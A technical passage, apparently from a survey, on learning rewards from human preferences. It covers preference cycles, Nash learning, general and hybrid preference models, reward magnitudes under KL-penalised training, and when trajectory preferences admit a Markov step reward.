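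The decomposition also applies to DPO, whose implicit reward has the same limits. Training the features and the reward together doesn't reliably find the best balance either. Dong and colleagues study a loop that fits a reward, shifts the responses towards those with high rewards, and fits again. Neither term is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next, and the loop can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss went up.

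### Nash learning

If no scalar fits, one option is to stop looking for the best response and look for a policy that no other policy beats. Munos and colleagues call this Nash learning from human feedback. The idea is slightly older, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and others with the first version. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a random person prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′. The goal is the policy π that maximises

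the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

This is a game between two policies, each trained to produce the response that people prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy would win more often if it alone changed. For the three equal groups, the equilibrium policy answers with A, B and C a third of the time each. It wins half of its comparisons with any other policy, whereas a policy that always gives the same answer loses two to one to some alternative.

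The solution also changes smoothly with the population. In the example where 30.3% of people belong to the first type, the equilibrium gives A and B a probability of 34.8% each and C 30.3%. A small change in the population changes these probabilities only slightly, while the reward-maximising policy jumps from one response to another.

To train such a policy, Munos and colleagues first fit a model that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts which one people prefer. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, samples one response from the current policy and another from a blend of the current and original policies. The first response's reward is the predicted probability that it wins. Training still uses a number, but that number depends on the response it is compared with and changes as the policies change. For policies small enough to store as a table of probabilities, they prove that the latest policy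 converges to the equilibrium of a version of the game with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Many earlier methods guarantee convergence only for an average of all past policies, which is impractical with language models because it requires storing every version. Munos and colleagues also trained language models to summarise text and compared them with an RLHF baseline, but the convergence proof doesn't cover these models.

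Nash learning can settle on a single response even when the preferences contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or penalties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when that response beats every other by a majority. In their four-response example, Nash learning always answers with D, although the other three responses form a cycle.

If three labellers rank four responses independently and uniformly at random, there is such a winner 8/9 of the time. As the number of responses n grows, this probability shrinks roughly like 1/√n, while the probability of having no cycle anywhere shrinks exponentially. Many panels will therefore have both a cycle and a clear winner, and for them a scalar can still identify the best response.

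### Replacing the number with a point on a circle

A preference model that reads two responses together is expensive, because it needs a separate reading for every pair, and its result can depend on which response comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model. It reads each response once but gives it several coordinates instead of one number. With two coordinates, a and b, the score for X over Y is

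s(X ≻ Y) = a(X) × b(Y) − b(X) × a(Y)

and the logistic function turns this score into a probability. Swapping X and Y reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the order of presentation can't matter.

If b is 1 for every response, the score is a(X) − a(Y), which is the Bradley-Terry model. If the responses lie on a circle, each one beats those in the half-turn ahead of it. For example, if A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle of radius about 0.89, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. More pairs of coordinates allow more complicated patterns, and Zhang and colleagues prove that n pairs are enough to reproduce any set of scores among n responses.

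Zhang and colleagues' model learned cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. They built the dataset to contain cycles, so the result doesn't show how common cycles are in ordinary preference data.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that a circle, which has two coordinates, cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. Each response beats only those in the half-turn ahead of it, and responses that all lie within one half-turn form a ranking, not a cycle. More coordinates make such a winner possible, but any fixed number of them will fail to represent one for some cycle.

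### Adding the scalar back

Huang and colleagues' solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds the two kinds of score together:

s(X ≻ Y) = r(X) − r(Y) + cyclic score of X over Y

The scalar reward represents the overall ranking, with the coordinates accounting for the remaining preferences. Suppose A, B and C are on the circle as before, each with a reward of 0, and a response D with a reward of 2 is added anywhere on the same circle. The cyclic score can't exceed about 0.8 in either direction, so D beats each of the others with a probability of at least 77%.

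This applies the principle of HodgeRank, from the previous section, to log-odds. Again, the cyclic part can be substantial even when the preferences contain no cycle. For the acyclic preferences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, the average log-odds give A, B and C rewards of 0.87, 0 and −0.87, and every pair has a cyclic remainder of about 0.46 in magnitude.

Huang and colleagues tested the three kinds of model on RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick the correct response out of four. These are the average accuracies, using the better of two sizes for the models with coordinates:

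| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The hybrid beats the scalar by 1.7 percentage points at the smaller model size and 0.85 at the larger. Huang and colleagues emphasise its results on questions with several equally good answers, but at the larger size the scores of 74.51% and 73.53% correspond to 76 and 75 correct answers out of 102, a difference of one question. Removing parts of the hybrid sometimes improved its score. Without the constraint that keeps the coordinates on a circle, the larger model reached 71.25%, more than the full method.

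A benchmark with one correct response per question is also a poor test for cycles, since a scalar can express that preference perfectly. Huang and colleagues test cycles more directly, using synthetic groups of four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all. The hybrid learned to recognise the winner faster than a general preference model with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy. A general preference model with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle.

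In practice, the two parts don't fully separate. The split requires the coordinates to average to zero across responses, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the "cyclic" part contained some ordinary ranking.

When training a policy, Huang and colleagues multiply the scalar part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t in round t. The cyclic part has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. With the smaller preference model, this schedule won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Standard self-play training won 40.9% with a scalar model and 42.1% with a general preference model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another set of prompts with an AI judge, the schedule scored 1.75 percentage points higher than the same hybrid with fixed weights. These results are some evidence for the hybrid, but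 the schedule gives most of the weight to the scalar part. With the larger preference model, the fixed weights did better than the schedule on one benchmark in the second round.

### A large gain that may have little to do with cycles

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest improvement. Its method samples eight responses per prompt and uses a general preference model to give each one three pairs of coordinates. For each pair, it calculates how well a response does on average against the other seven, then rescales these averages so that all three pairs have the same spread. A weighted sum of the three results determines how strongly training encourages the response. A controller reduces a pair's weight if the differences between responses become concentrated in that pair, which could mean that the policy is exploiting it.

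Umer and colleagues started every run from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, after correcting for length. The table shows the results with the larger reward models. The first two methods train on batches of responses collected between rounds, and the third samples new responses at every step.

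| Training method | With a scalar reward model | With a general preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play preference optimisation | 42.55% | 39.45% |
| General preference optimisation | 40.37% | 38.98% |
| Group-relative training | 41.92% | 56.51% |

In the first two rows, the general preference model did worse than the scalar. Its answers were also much longer, up to 3,249 tokens on average, and won more often before the correction for length. It did better than the scalar only with Umer and colleagues' own method, in the last row, where its answers were shorter too.

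This advantage probably doesn't come from representing cycles. The weighted sum is a single number for each response, so the policy update has no information about which response beat which. In a symmetric cycle, each response's wins and losses cancel out, so every number is zero and the policy learns nothing, just as it would from equal scalar rewards. Reducing the model to one pair of coordinates lowered the result to 44.21%, even though one pair is enough to represent a cycle. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from keeping several qualities separate until after rescaling, so that no single one dominates.

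The 14.6-point gap may also overstate the method's advantage. Umer and colleagues compare the methods at the third epoch, but the scalar baseline peaked earlier, so a developer who stopped sooner would have seen a smaller difference. The controller accounts for 3.67 points of the gap, and the scalar baseline had no equivalent. The remaining 11 points are still a lot, but they come from one base model and an AI judge. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the controller will stabilize, and that poor settings can make it oscillate.

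### The case for keeping one number

Many observed cycles may be noise from the random errors in the standard model that Zeng and colleagues describe. If three items have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a Bradley-Terry judge compares each pair once with independent errors, the judgments form a cycle 13% of the time, or 25% if the rewards are equal. So random errors alone could produce the rates of 5 to 9% given in the previous section for AI judges comparing groups of four.

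A scalar is also easier to inspect. A developer can sort responses by reward and read the top ones for flaws that the policy might exploit. A cyclic model scores a response only relative to an opponent, so the developer has no single ranking to read. General preference models and hybrids also process each response only once, so scalar models no longer have a clear advantage in compute. The extra work is now mainly in training, which needs an opponent or additional settings to tune.

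A mixed policy may not be what anyone wants. For the three equal groups, always answering with A gives one group its first choice, one its second and one its last. Mixing the three answers equally gives everyone each of these outcomes a third of the time. The average rank is the same, so mixing shares the disappointment equally but doesn't reduce it. That may be fairer for questions of taste that many people ask, but someone who asks about a drug dose twice should get the same answer. If the system can identify a user's group, it can give each group its first choice, and a separate scalar reward for each group is enough.

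### How to tell a real cycle from noise

Repeating the comparisons can help distinguish a real cycle from noise. If the cycle is noise, the majority on at least one pair should vanish or reverse as the number of comparisons grows. If A really beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, then with 100 independent comparisons per pair, all three majorities would be at least two standard errors above one half about four times in five. Cycles with majorities of 51% matter less, and they need around 10,000 comparisons per pair to reach two standard errors on average.

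The direction of the cycles helps too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and the reverse cycle are equally likely, whatever the rewards, because the ratio of their probabilities is e raised to the loop sum, which is zero. For a true two-thirds cycle, the ratio is (2/3)³ to (1/3)³, or eight to one. A lopsided ratio rules out Bradley-Terry but doesn't prove a cycle. The acyclic preferences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 also give a lopsided ratio, four to one, so confirming a cycle still requires checking the three majorities.

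A stable cycle can still be a systematic error, such as a bias that appears only when two responses have similar lengths. On questions with known answers, any cycle must contain a mistake. On questions of taste, researchers would need to know who made each judgement. If each person is consistent and only the pooled preferences form a cycle, the cycle reflects real disagreement between people. If one person's preferences repeatedly form the same cycle, separate ratings of accuracy, clarity and other qualities could show whether a rule like the ones above explains it. Researchers could also show that person all three responses together and ask whether they still stand by each choice.

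The best evidence would be a cyclic model that, after training on some people's comparisons, predicts the direction of cycles among other people judging new responses, and does so better than a scalar model. None of the experiments in this section ran this test on naturally occurring cycles. Ordinary preference datasets can't support it, because most of their responses appear in only one comparison.

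## Do the sizes of the rewards matter, or only their order?

If the preferences contain no cycle, infinitely many sets of rewards are consistent with them, so the choice of scoring rule determines which set is used. Scoring four ranked responses by their position in a topological sort gives them rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The gaps are equal because the rewards are based on position, not on how much better the judge found each response. Whether this arbitrary spacing does harm depends on how training uses the rewards.

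### Where order is enough

Picking the best of several known responses requires only their order. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the model writes n responses and a program returns the one with the highest reward. Squaring positive rewards, taking their logarithms or transforming them in any other way that keeps their order would not change the choice.

*InfAlign* (2024) defines a "calibrated" reward, which is roughly a response's percentile among the original model's own responses to the same prompt. All rewards that rank responses in the same order give the same calibrated reward. The sizes of the gaps between calibrated rewards depend on how often the original model produces each kind of response. If nearly all its responses fall between two answers in quality, those two get calibrated rewards near 1 and 0, even if the judge only slightly prefers the better one.

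### A sure thing against a coin flip

The sizes of the rewards matter when outcomes depend on chance. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that knowing the order x ≻ y ≻ z isn't enough to determine whether y is better than a coin flip between x and z.

But order does settle some choices between gambles. The expected reward of a policy over x, y and z equals

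r(z) + P(y or better) × (r(y) − r(z)) + P(x) × (r(x) − r(y))

Both gaps are positive, so a policy with a higher chance of x and a higher chance of "y or better" has a higher expected reward for every order-consistent choice of rewards. The sizes of the gaps matter when one policy has the higher chance of x and the other has the higher chance of "y or better".

A language model faces such gambles because it samples its responses at random, and also because it can't always tell which situation it is in. Zhao and colleagues describe a model that can't distinguish three questions and must use one strategy for all of them. These values follow the pattern of their example:

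| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

C is the best strategy, although it doesn't come first on any question, and standard RLHF would choose A. If C were worth only 0.1 on the third question, the comparisons would not change, but A would be the best strategy. No algorithm given only the comparisons can choose the best strategy in both cases.

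Zhao and colleagues also show that, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, the worst-case ratio between the best available model and the trained one grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They suspect that this loss affects reasoning in particular, because a cautious style that often backtracks looks clumsy on easy problems but helps on hard ones. The theorem describes the worst case, so we can't infer from it how much a typical model loses.

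### Building the numbers from gambles

The von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem from the first section gives a utility that ranks all gambles correctly if the judge's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. To state the last two axioms exactly, let L, M and N be gambles, and let pL + (1 − p)N mean "L with probability p, otherwise N".

- Continuity. If M lies between L and N, there is some p for which the judge is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
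- Independence. L is at least as good as M exactly when (1 − p)L + pN is at least as good as (1 − p)M + pN, for any p below 1.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining that a coin toss has already decided whether the judge gets N, but the judge hasn't seen the result. If the judge gets N, the choice between L and M makes no difference. Otherwise, the judge gets whichever of the two they chose. The chance of getting N therefore gives the judge no reason to reverse that choice.

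The converse of the theorem also holds, since a judge who always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of some utility u satisfies all four axioms.

The proof shows how to find the numbers. Suppose a user asks about a drug dose, and the possible responses, from best to worst, are a clear correct answer, a rambling correct answer, a refusal and a dangerously wrong dose. We give the clear answer a utility of 1 and the dangerous dose a utility of 0. We then ask the judge what chance of the clear answer would make a gamble between these two exactly as good as a certain refusal. If the chance is 90%, the refusal has a utility of 0.9. If the rambling answer is as good as a gamble with a 99% chance of the clear answer, its utility is 0.99.

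We can use these numbers to rank every policy. By independence, we can replace each response with its equivalent gamble between the clear answer and the dangerous dose, which turns the whole policy into one such gamble. The policy's expected utility is the chance that this gamble gives the clear answer, and the judge prefers the policy with the higher chance.

Evenly spaced rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 keep the same order but would be a poor choice here. A policy that gives the clear answer half the time and the dangerous dose half the time has an expected reward of 1.5, which is higher than the 1 for always refusing. With the utilities as rewards, always refusing has the higher expected reward, 0.9 compared with 0.5.

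Since the zero point and unit are arbitrary, the two ends could also be 50 and −50, which would give the rambling answer 49 and the refusal 40. In general, we can replace u only with a × u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. Once the two ends are fixed, the indifference points determine all the values between them. A judge who prefers a refusal to any gamble with the slightest chance of a dangerous dose has no such utility, because that preference violates continuity.

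### Training with a penalty

Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from the original model, π₀. For one prompt, training then maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β × Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

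β ln Z − β × Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π\*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is another Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique optimum.

Here are the results for four rewards that all rank A above B above C, when the original model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 and β is 1:

| Rewards of A, B, C | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
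|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 20, 10, 0 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

With the rewards in the first two rows, the trained model still answers mostly with B, and with those in the other two it answers mostly with A. The last row multiplies the rewards in the second row by ten, which has the same effect as dividing β by ten. As the penalty approaches zero, the policy moves all its probability to the best response, and only the order matters again. But no reward can raise the probability of a response that the original model never gives. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes this kind of training as reweighting responses that the base model already supports.

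With β fixed, the size of every gap between rewards for the same prompt matters. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) credits Rafailov and others with observing that one can solve the formula for the reward, as in the derivation above. The trained policy therefore determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, so two rewards with different gaps can't have the same optimal policy. DPO's implicit reward comes from the same equation.

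*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows how the gaps between Bradley-Terry rewards can distort this kind of training. Suppose two responses beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. People would see little difference in quality between them, but their rewards differ by about 2.3. With β at 1, training therefore multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about ten.

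"Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models" proposes replacing the reward r with ln σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of a reference answer. The new reward is the logarithm of the probability of beating that answer. With it, the ratio rises by a factor of only 1.01. For harmlessness, the reference answer is a stock refusal. For helpfulness, r_ref is an estimate of the reward that 85% of the original model's responses fall below.

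The transformation never changes the order of two responses to the same prompt, so comparing the transformed and untransformed rewards shows the effect of their sizes alone. Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with each reward, separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. At the same distance from the starting model, the models trained with the transformed reward won more comparisons. One of the two automatic judges had learned from the same preference data as the reward model, so it may share some of the reward model's faults, but the other was a separately prompted PaLM 2.

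When developers add rewards together, the sizes can even affect how responses rank. Suppose one response beats its reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another does so 45% and 99% of the time. Their Bradley-Terry rewards add up to the same total. With the transformed rewards, the first response has the higher total, and training favours it by a factor of about 1.8.

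### Asking how much better

One way to learn how much better one response is than another is to ask labellers. Whitfill and Slocum had five labellers state how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. The reward is then fitted so that the difference between two responses' rewards matches the stated amount as closely as possible. If the amounts are accurate and cover every pair, maximising this reward always finds the best available model.

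Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, a version of DPO trained on the amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the new version was right in 44 and ordinary DPO in 16, counting ties between the models as right for both.

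In full training on the same kind of data, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time for the new version and 51.1% for the other. When comparisons were weighted by the amounts, the new version scored 56.7% and the other 52.8%. But the new version did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. That is a good result if the amounts are right, since a model with limited capacity should give up small gains for large ones. A simulation showed a much bigger benefit, a 50% higher average reward, but there the same reward model supplied the exact gaps and later scored the results.

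Whitfill and Slocum also report that the new version predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the new version had been trained to predict amounts and squared error can be high just because a reward uses a different scale. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a reward and a large positive multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank all policies identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

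Using money has its own problems, because the labellers didn't pay anything and the same sum means more to some people than to others. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeller's amounts, which makes the scales comparable only if all labellers care equally about the answers overall.

Choices between gambles are another source of information about reward sizes, and the theorem requires such choices. A person can be asked whether they prefer B for certain, or A with probability p and otherwise C. Each answer can halve the range of p that contains their indifference point, so seven answers narrow it to less than one percentage point. Sixteen responses with a known best and worst would take 98 questions, fewer than the 120 needed to compare every pair, but putting different prompts on a common scale would take further gambles. In experiments,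 people also make choices that violate independence, most famously in the Allais paradox, and then no utility fits all their answers. Whitfill and Slocum leave this approach to future work.

### Does frequent agreement mean a large difference?

Bradley-Terry models estimate the sizes of reward differences from how often judges disagree, so judges don't have to answer questions about money or gambles. But the rate of disagreement measures how obvious a difference is, as in the example of the spelling error and the dangerous medical advice. This matches how much the difference matters only if judges are equally good at perceiving every kind of difference.

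Preference frequencies can rank reward differences in the wrong order when judges' errors are larger for some comparisons than for others. Suppose the errors are normally distributed. If fixing a typo is worth 0.1 and judges' errors about that value have a standard deviation of 0.05, 98% of judges prefer the corrected version. If fixing a subtle flaw in a legal argument is worth 10 but the errors have a standard deviation of 20, only 69% prefer the better argument. The reward gap inferred by a Bradley-Terry model is then more than four times as large for the typo, although fixing it is worth a hundredth as much.

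Some preference frequencies contain no information about the size of the gap between two responses. A judge whose only mistake is pressing the wrong button 10% of the time picks the better response in 90% of comparisons, whether the gap is tiny or enormous. Wang and colleagues' transformation changes how strongly training reacts to near-certain wins, but it starts from the same frequencies, so it still can't distinguish the typo from the medical error.

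Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley-Terry on the grounds that it implies a logistic distribution of the stated amounts, whereas the real distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails. This doesn't seem decisive, because the logistic curve in Bradley-Terry describes how judgements of a single pair vary. The amounts come from thousands of different pairs, whose true gaps could have almost any distribution.

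The frequencies can still be useful. Among pairs that differ in the same way, such as two summaries of one article with different numbers of factual errors, a difference that more people notice may well be larger. The assumption is riskiest when one reward has to cover spelling, style, facts and safety together.

### What comparisons can identify

Even if the assumptions about judges are correct, comparisons don't fully determine the reward. If two reward functions give the same predictions for every comparison, no amount of data can distinguish them. The difference between them does no harm if both rank policies in the same order.

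Adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change a language model's best policy, with or without a penalty. Multiplying the rewards for one prompt by ten can change it, because it changes how much performance on other prompts is worth giving up to improve on that one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all models in the same way exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The multiplier must be the same for every prompt, but the constant may differ between prompts.

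When a task has several steps, the corresponding change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero for states that end the run. The reward of a step from s to s′ then changes by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot at a door can stop there for a reward of 0.8, or go through a hall to a charger, where it gets a reward of 1 and stops. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Give the door a potential of 2 and the hall a potential of 0.5:

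| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step from door to hall | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 2 = −1.55 |
| Step from hall to charger | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Return of the route to the charger | 0.9 | −1.55 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −1.1 |
| Return of stopping at the door | 0.8 | 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 |

Shaping changes the individual rewards considerably, but it lowers both returns by exactly 2, the potential of the starting state, so the route to the charger is still better by 0.1. The hall's potential cancels out because the first step adds 0.9 × 0.5 and the second subtracts the same amount after discounting. In the special case of a model that gives a single response, the prompt is the only state with a potential, so shaping subtracts the same constant from every response's reward.

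Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the rewards do not affect the results of different kinds of comparison. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies those that preserve the ordering of policies. The table leaves out changes to steps that can never occur. "Noisy" means that judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known level of noise.

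| What stays the same | Changes to the reward that have no effect on it |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | none |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states |
| Noise-free comparisons of parts of trajectories | positive scaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and keeps zero at zero |
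| Noise-free comparisons of whole trajectories | positive scaling, the same kind of shaping, and possibly more |
| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | positive scaling and the same kind of shaping |
| The ordering of all policies | positive scaling, any potential shaping, and redistribution between the possible results of an action |

Comparisons identify enough of the reward if any change to the reward that leaves the comparisons the same also leaves the ranking of policies the same. This holds for comparisons between gambles and for noisy comparisons. It may not hold for noise-free comparisons between parts of trajectories, because these may reveal only the order of the rewards, and an order doesn't determine whether a middle outcome is better than a coin flip between the best and the worst.

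The favourable result for noisy comparisons depends on the strict conditions in the first section. Zhao and colleagues state that their impossibility result still holds under a version of Bradley-Terry noise, so noise can't reliably replace asking about the sizes of rewards.

Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same. For example, if an action leads left or right with equal probability, rewards of 1 for each result could become 2 for left and 0 for right. The ranking of policies stays the same because a policy can't control which result occurs. But a judge comparing two trajectories sees which result occurred in each, so the change would affect the judge's comparisons.

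That is useful when the environment changes. If the floor becomes slippery and the action now leads left 90% of the time, the first reward still averages 1, while the second averages 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from data that doesn't reveal redistribution may be arbitrarily wrong for actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. Learning a reward by watching an expert act has this weakness, even if the expert is perfect. Comparing trajectories avoids it, provided the judge has seen the outcomes that matter in the new environment.

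## When can preferences over whole sequences become a reward for each step?

For single responses, an order-consistent reward exists whenever the preferences contain no cycle. The absence of cycles no longer guarantees such a reward when a judge compares whole trajectories and training needs a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. Trajectories share steps, so raising one trajectory's return can also raise the returns of others.

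### A preference that no step reward can express

Abel and colleagues show this with an agent that has two actions in each of two states and should choose a different action in each. For example, suppose the agent packs lunch and then dinner, each meal can be fish or rice, and the judge wants one of each. L and D are the rewards for lunch and dinner, and γ is the discount factor.

| Lunch | Dinner | Verdict | Return |
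|---|---|---|---|
| fish | rice | good | L(fish) + γD(rice) |
| rice | fish | good | L(rice) + γD(fish) |
| fish | fish | bad | L(fish) + γD(fish) |
| rice | rice | bad | L(rice) + γD(rice) |

The returns of the two good trajectories add up to the same sum as those of the two bad ones, L(fish) + L(rice) + γD(fish) + γD(rice). So no choice of rewards and discount factor can give both good trajectories higher returns than both bad ones. Yet the preference graph has no cycle, because all four arrows run from good to bad. A reward of 1 for each whole good trajectory and 0 for each whole bad one would match all four preferences.

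A reward can easily single out one of the good trajectories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that if the goal is one particular deterministic policy, a reward of 1 for following it and −1 for departing from it is enough. The difficulty is in making two policies optimal without also making mixtures of them optimal. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward exactly when it consists of every policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions in each state. Here both lists would have to contain fish and rice, so the bad combinations would be optimal too. The task "always go in the same direction" can't be expressed for the same reason, and no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

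A weaker requirement, that every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one even if the acceptable ones aren't equally good, can sometimes be met when the stricter one can't. If the judge objects only to fish twice, rewards of 1 for rice and 0 for fish give undiscounted returns of 2 for rice twice, 1 for either mixed order and 0 for fish twice. But no reward meets even this weaker requirement in the original task. A policy that isn't optimal can always be improved, or at least brought closer to an optimal one without lowering its return, by changing its action in one state at a time. So it must be possible to get from each acceptable policy to an optimal one through single changes, with every policy along the way acceptable. Fish-then-rice and rice-then-fish differ in both states, and both policies in between are unacceptable.

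Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. People don't choose their goals at random, so these results don't show how often real tasks lack a suitable reward.

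*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the result as if every finite environment contained such a task. That is too strong, because with one state and two actions, a reward can favour either action or neither, which covers every possible set of acceptable policies.

### A test for any finite list of preferences

For a trajectory τ, let c(τ; s, a) be the discounted number of times it takes action a in state s, so that an occurrence after k steps counts as γᵏ. The return is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards:

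G(τ) = sum over s, a of c(τ; s, a) × r(s, a)

Each strict preference τ ≻ τ′ becomes one linear inequality:

sum over s, a of (c(τ; s, a) − c(τ′; s, a)) × r(s, a) ≥ 1

The margin of 1 is arbitrary, because we can scale the rewards until the smallest gap reaches 1. A Markov reward that respects every preference exists exactly when these inequalities have a solution, which linear programming can find efficiently. Abel and colleagues propose this method, although their paper prints the inequality for trajectories the wrong way round. If a tie means that two sequences are equally good, we add an equation.

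If there is no solution, there is a short proof of that fact. It consists of weights on the preferences, none negative and not all zero, for which the winners and the losers contain the same steps:

sum over preferences i of wᵢ × (c(winnerᵢ; s, a) − c(loserᵢ; s, a)) = 0, for every s and a

In the example, two preferences with a weight of 1 each are enough to produce a contradiction. Preferring fish-then-rice to fish-then-fish requires D(rice) > D(fish), and preferring rice-then-fish to rice-then-rice requires D(fish) > D(rice).

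Such weights rule out a reward because multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding the results would give zero on the left and a positive number on the right. For the converse, we treat each preference's difference in step counts as a point and consider all weighted averages of these points. If none of the averages is zero, let r be the one closest to zero. The sum in the inequality above must then be positive for every preference. If it were zero or negative for some preference, moving from r towards that preference's point would give an average closer to zero, which contradicts the choice of r. So r, suitably scaled, is a valid reward. This result is Gordan's theorem.

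A preference cycle is a special case, because each trajectory in it wins once and loses once, so its steps appear equally often on the winning and losing sides. When every item is a single response, different items share no steps, so the two sides can balance only if some responses form a cycle. The test then reduces to the theorem for single responses.

If no reward for each step fits the preferences, and there are k different steps, then some set of at most k + 1 preferences is enough to prove it. A developer can show those preferences to the judge and ask whether any of them is mistaken, or whether the steps leave out something the judge cares about.

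The same test works for preferences between policies if we replace the counts with expected counts. Ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 deterministic policies, which is too many to rank. Given a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues need only compare each one with the policies that differ from it in a single state's action. Finding a suitable reward becomes NP-hard if the rewards must come from a finite set such as 0 and 1. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, because the same policy visits different states in different environments.

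### Which preferences over gambles have a step reward?

The inequalities test a list of comparisons. A second line of work concerns the conditions a judge's preferences must satisfy for there to be a step reward that also ranks gambles between trajectories correctly. It starts from the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of the previous section and adds a fifth.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that the four axioms alone already give a kind of reward. They provide a utility u for every history, so we can reward a step by how much it raises the utility:

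reward of step t after history h = u(h, then t) − u(h)

These rewards sum to the utility of the whole history, up to a constant. In this sense the reward hypothesis is trivially true for any judge who satisfies the four axioms. But the reward for packing rice at dinner then depends on lunch, and in general on everything that has happened. The fifth axiom is needed to make the reward Markov.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's **memorylessness** axiom requires that a shared past never change how the judge ranks what comes next. For any shared past t and any gambles L and M over continuations, the judge prefers L to M exactly when they prefer "t, then L" to "t, then M". The packing task violates this axiom because which dinner is better depends on the lunch.

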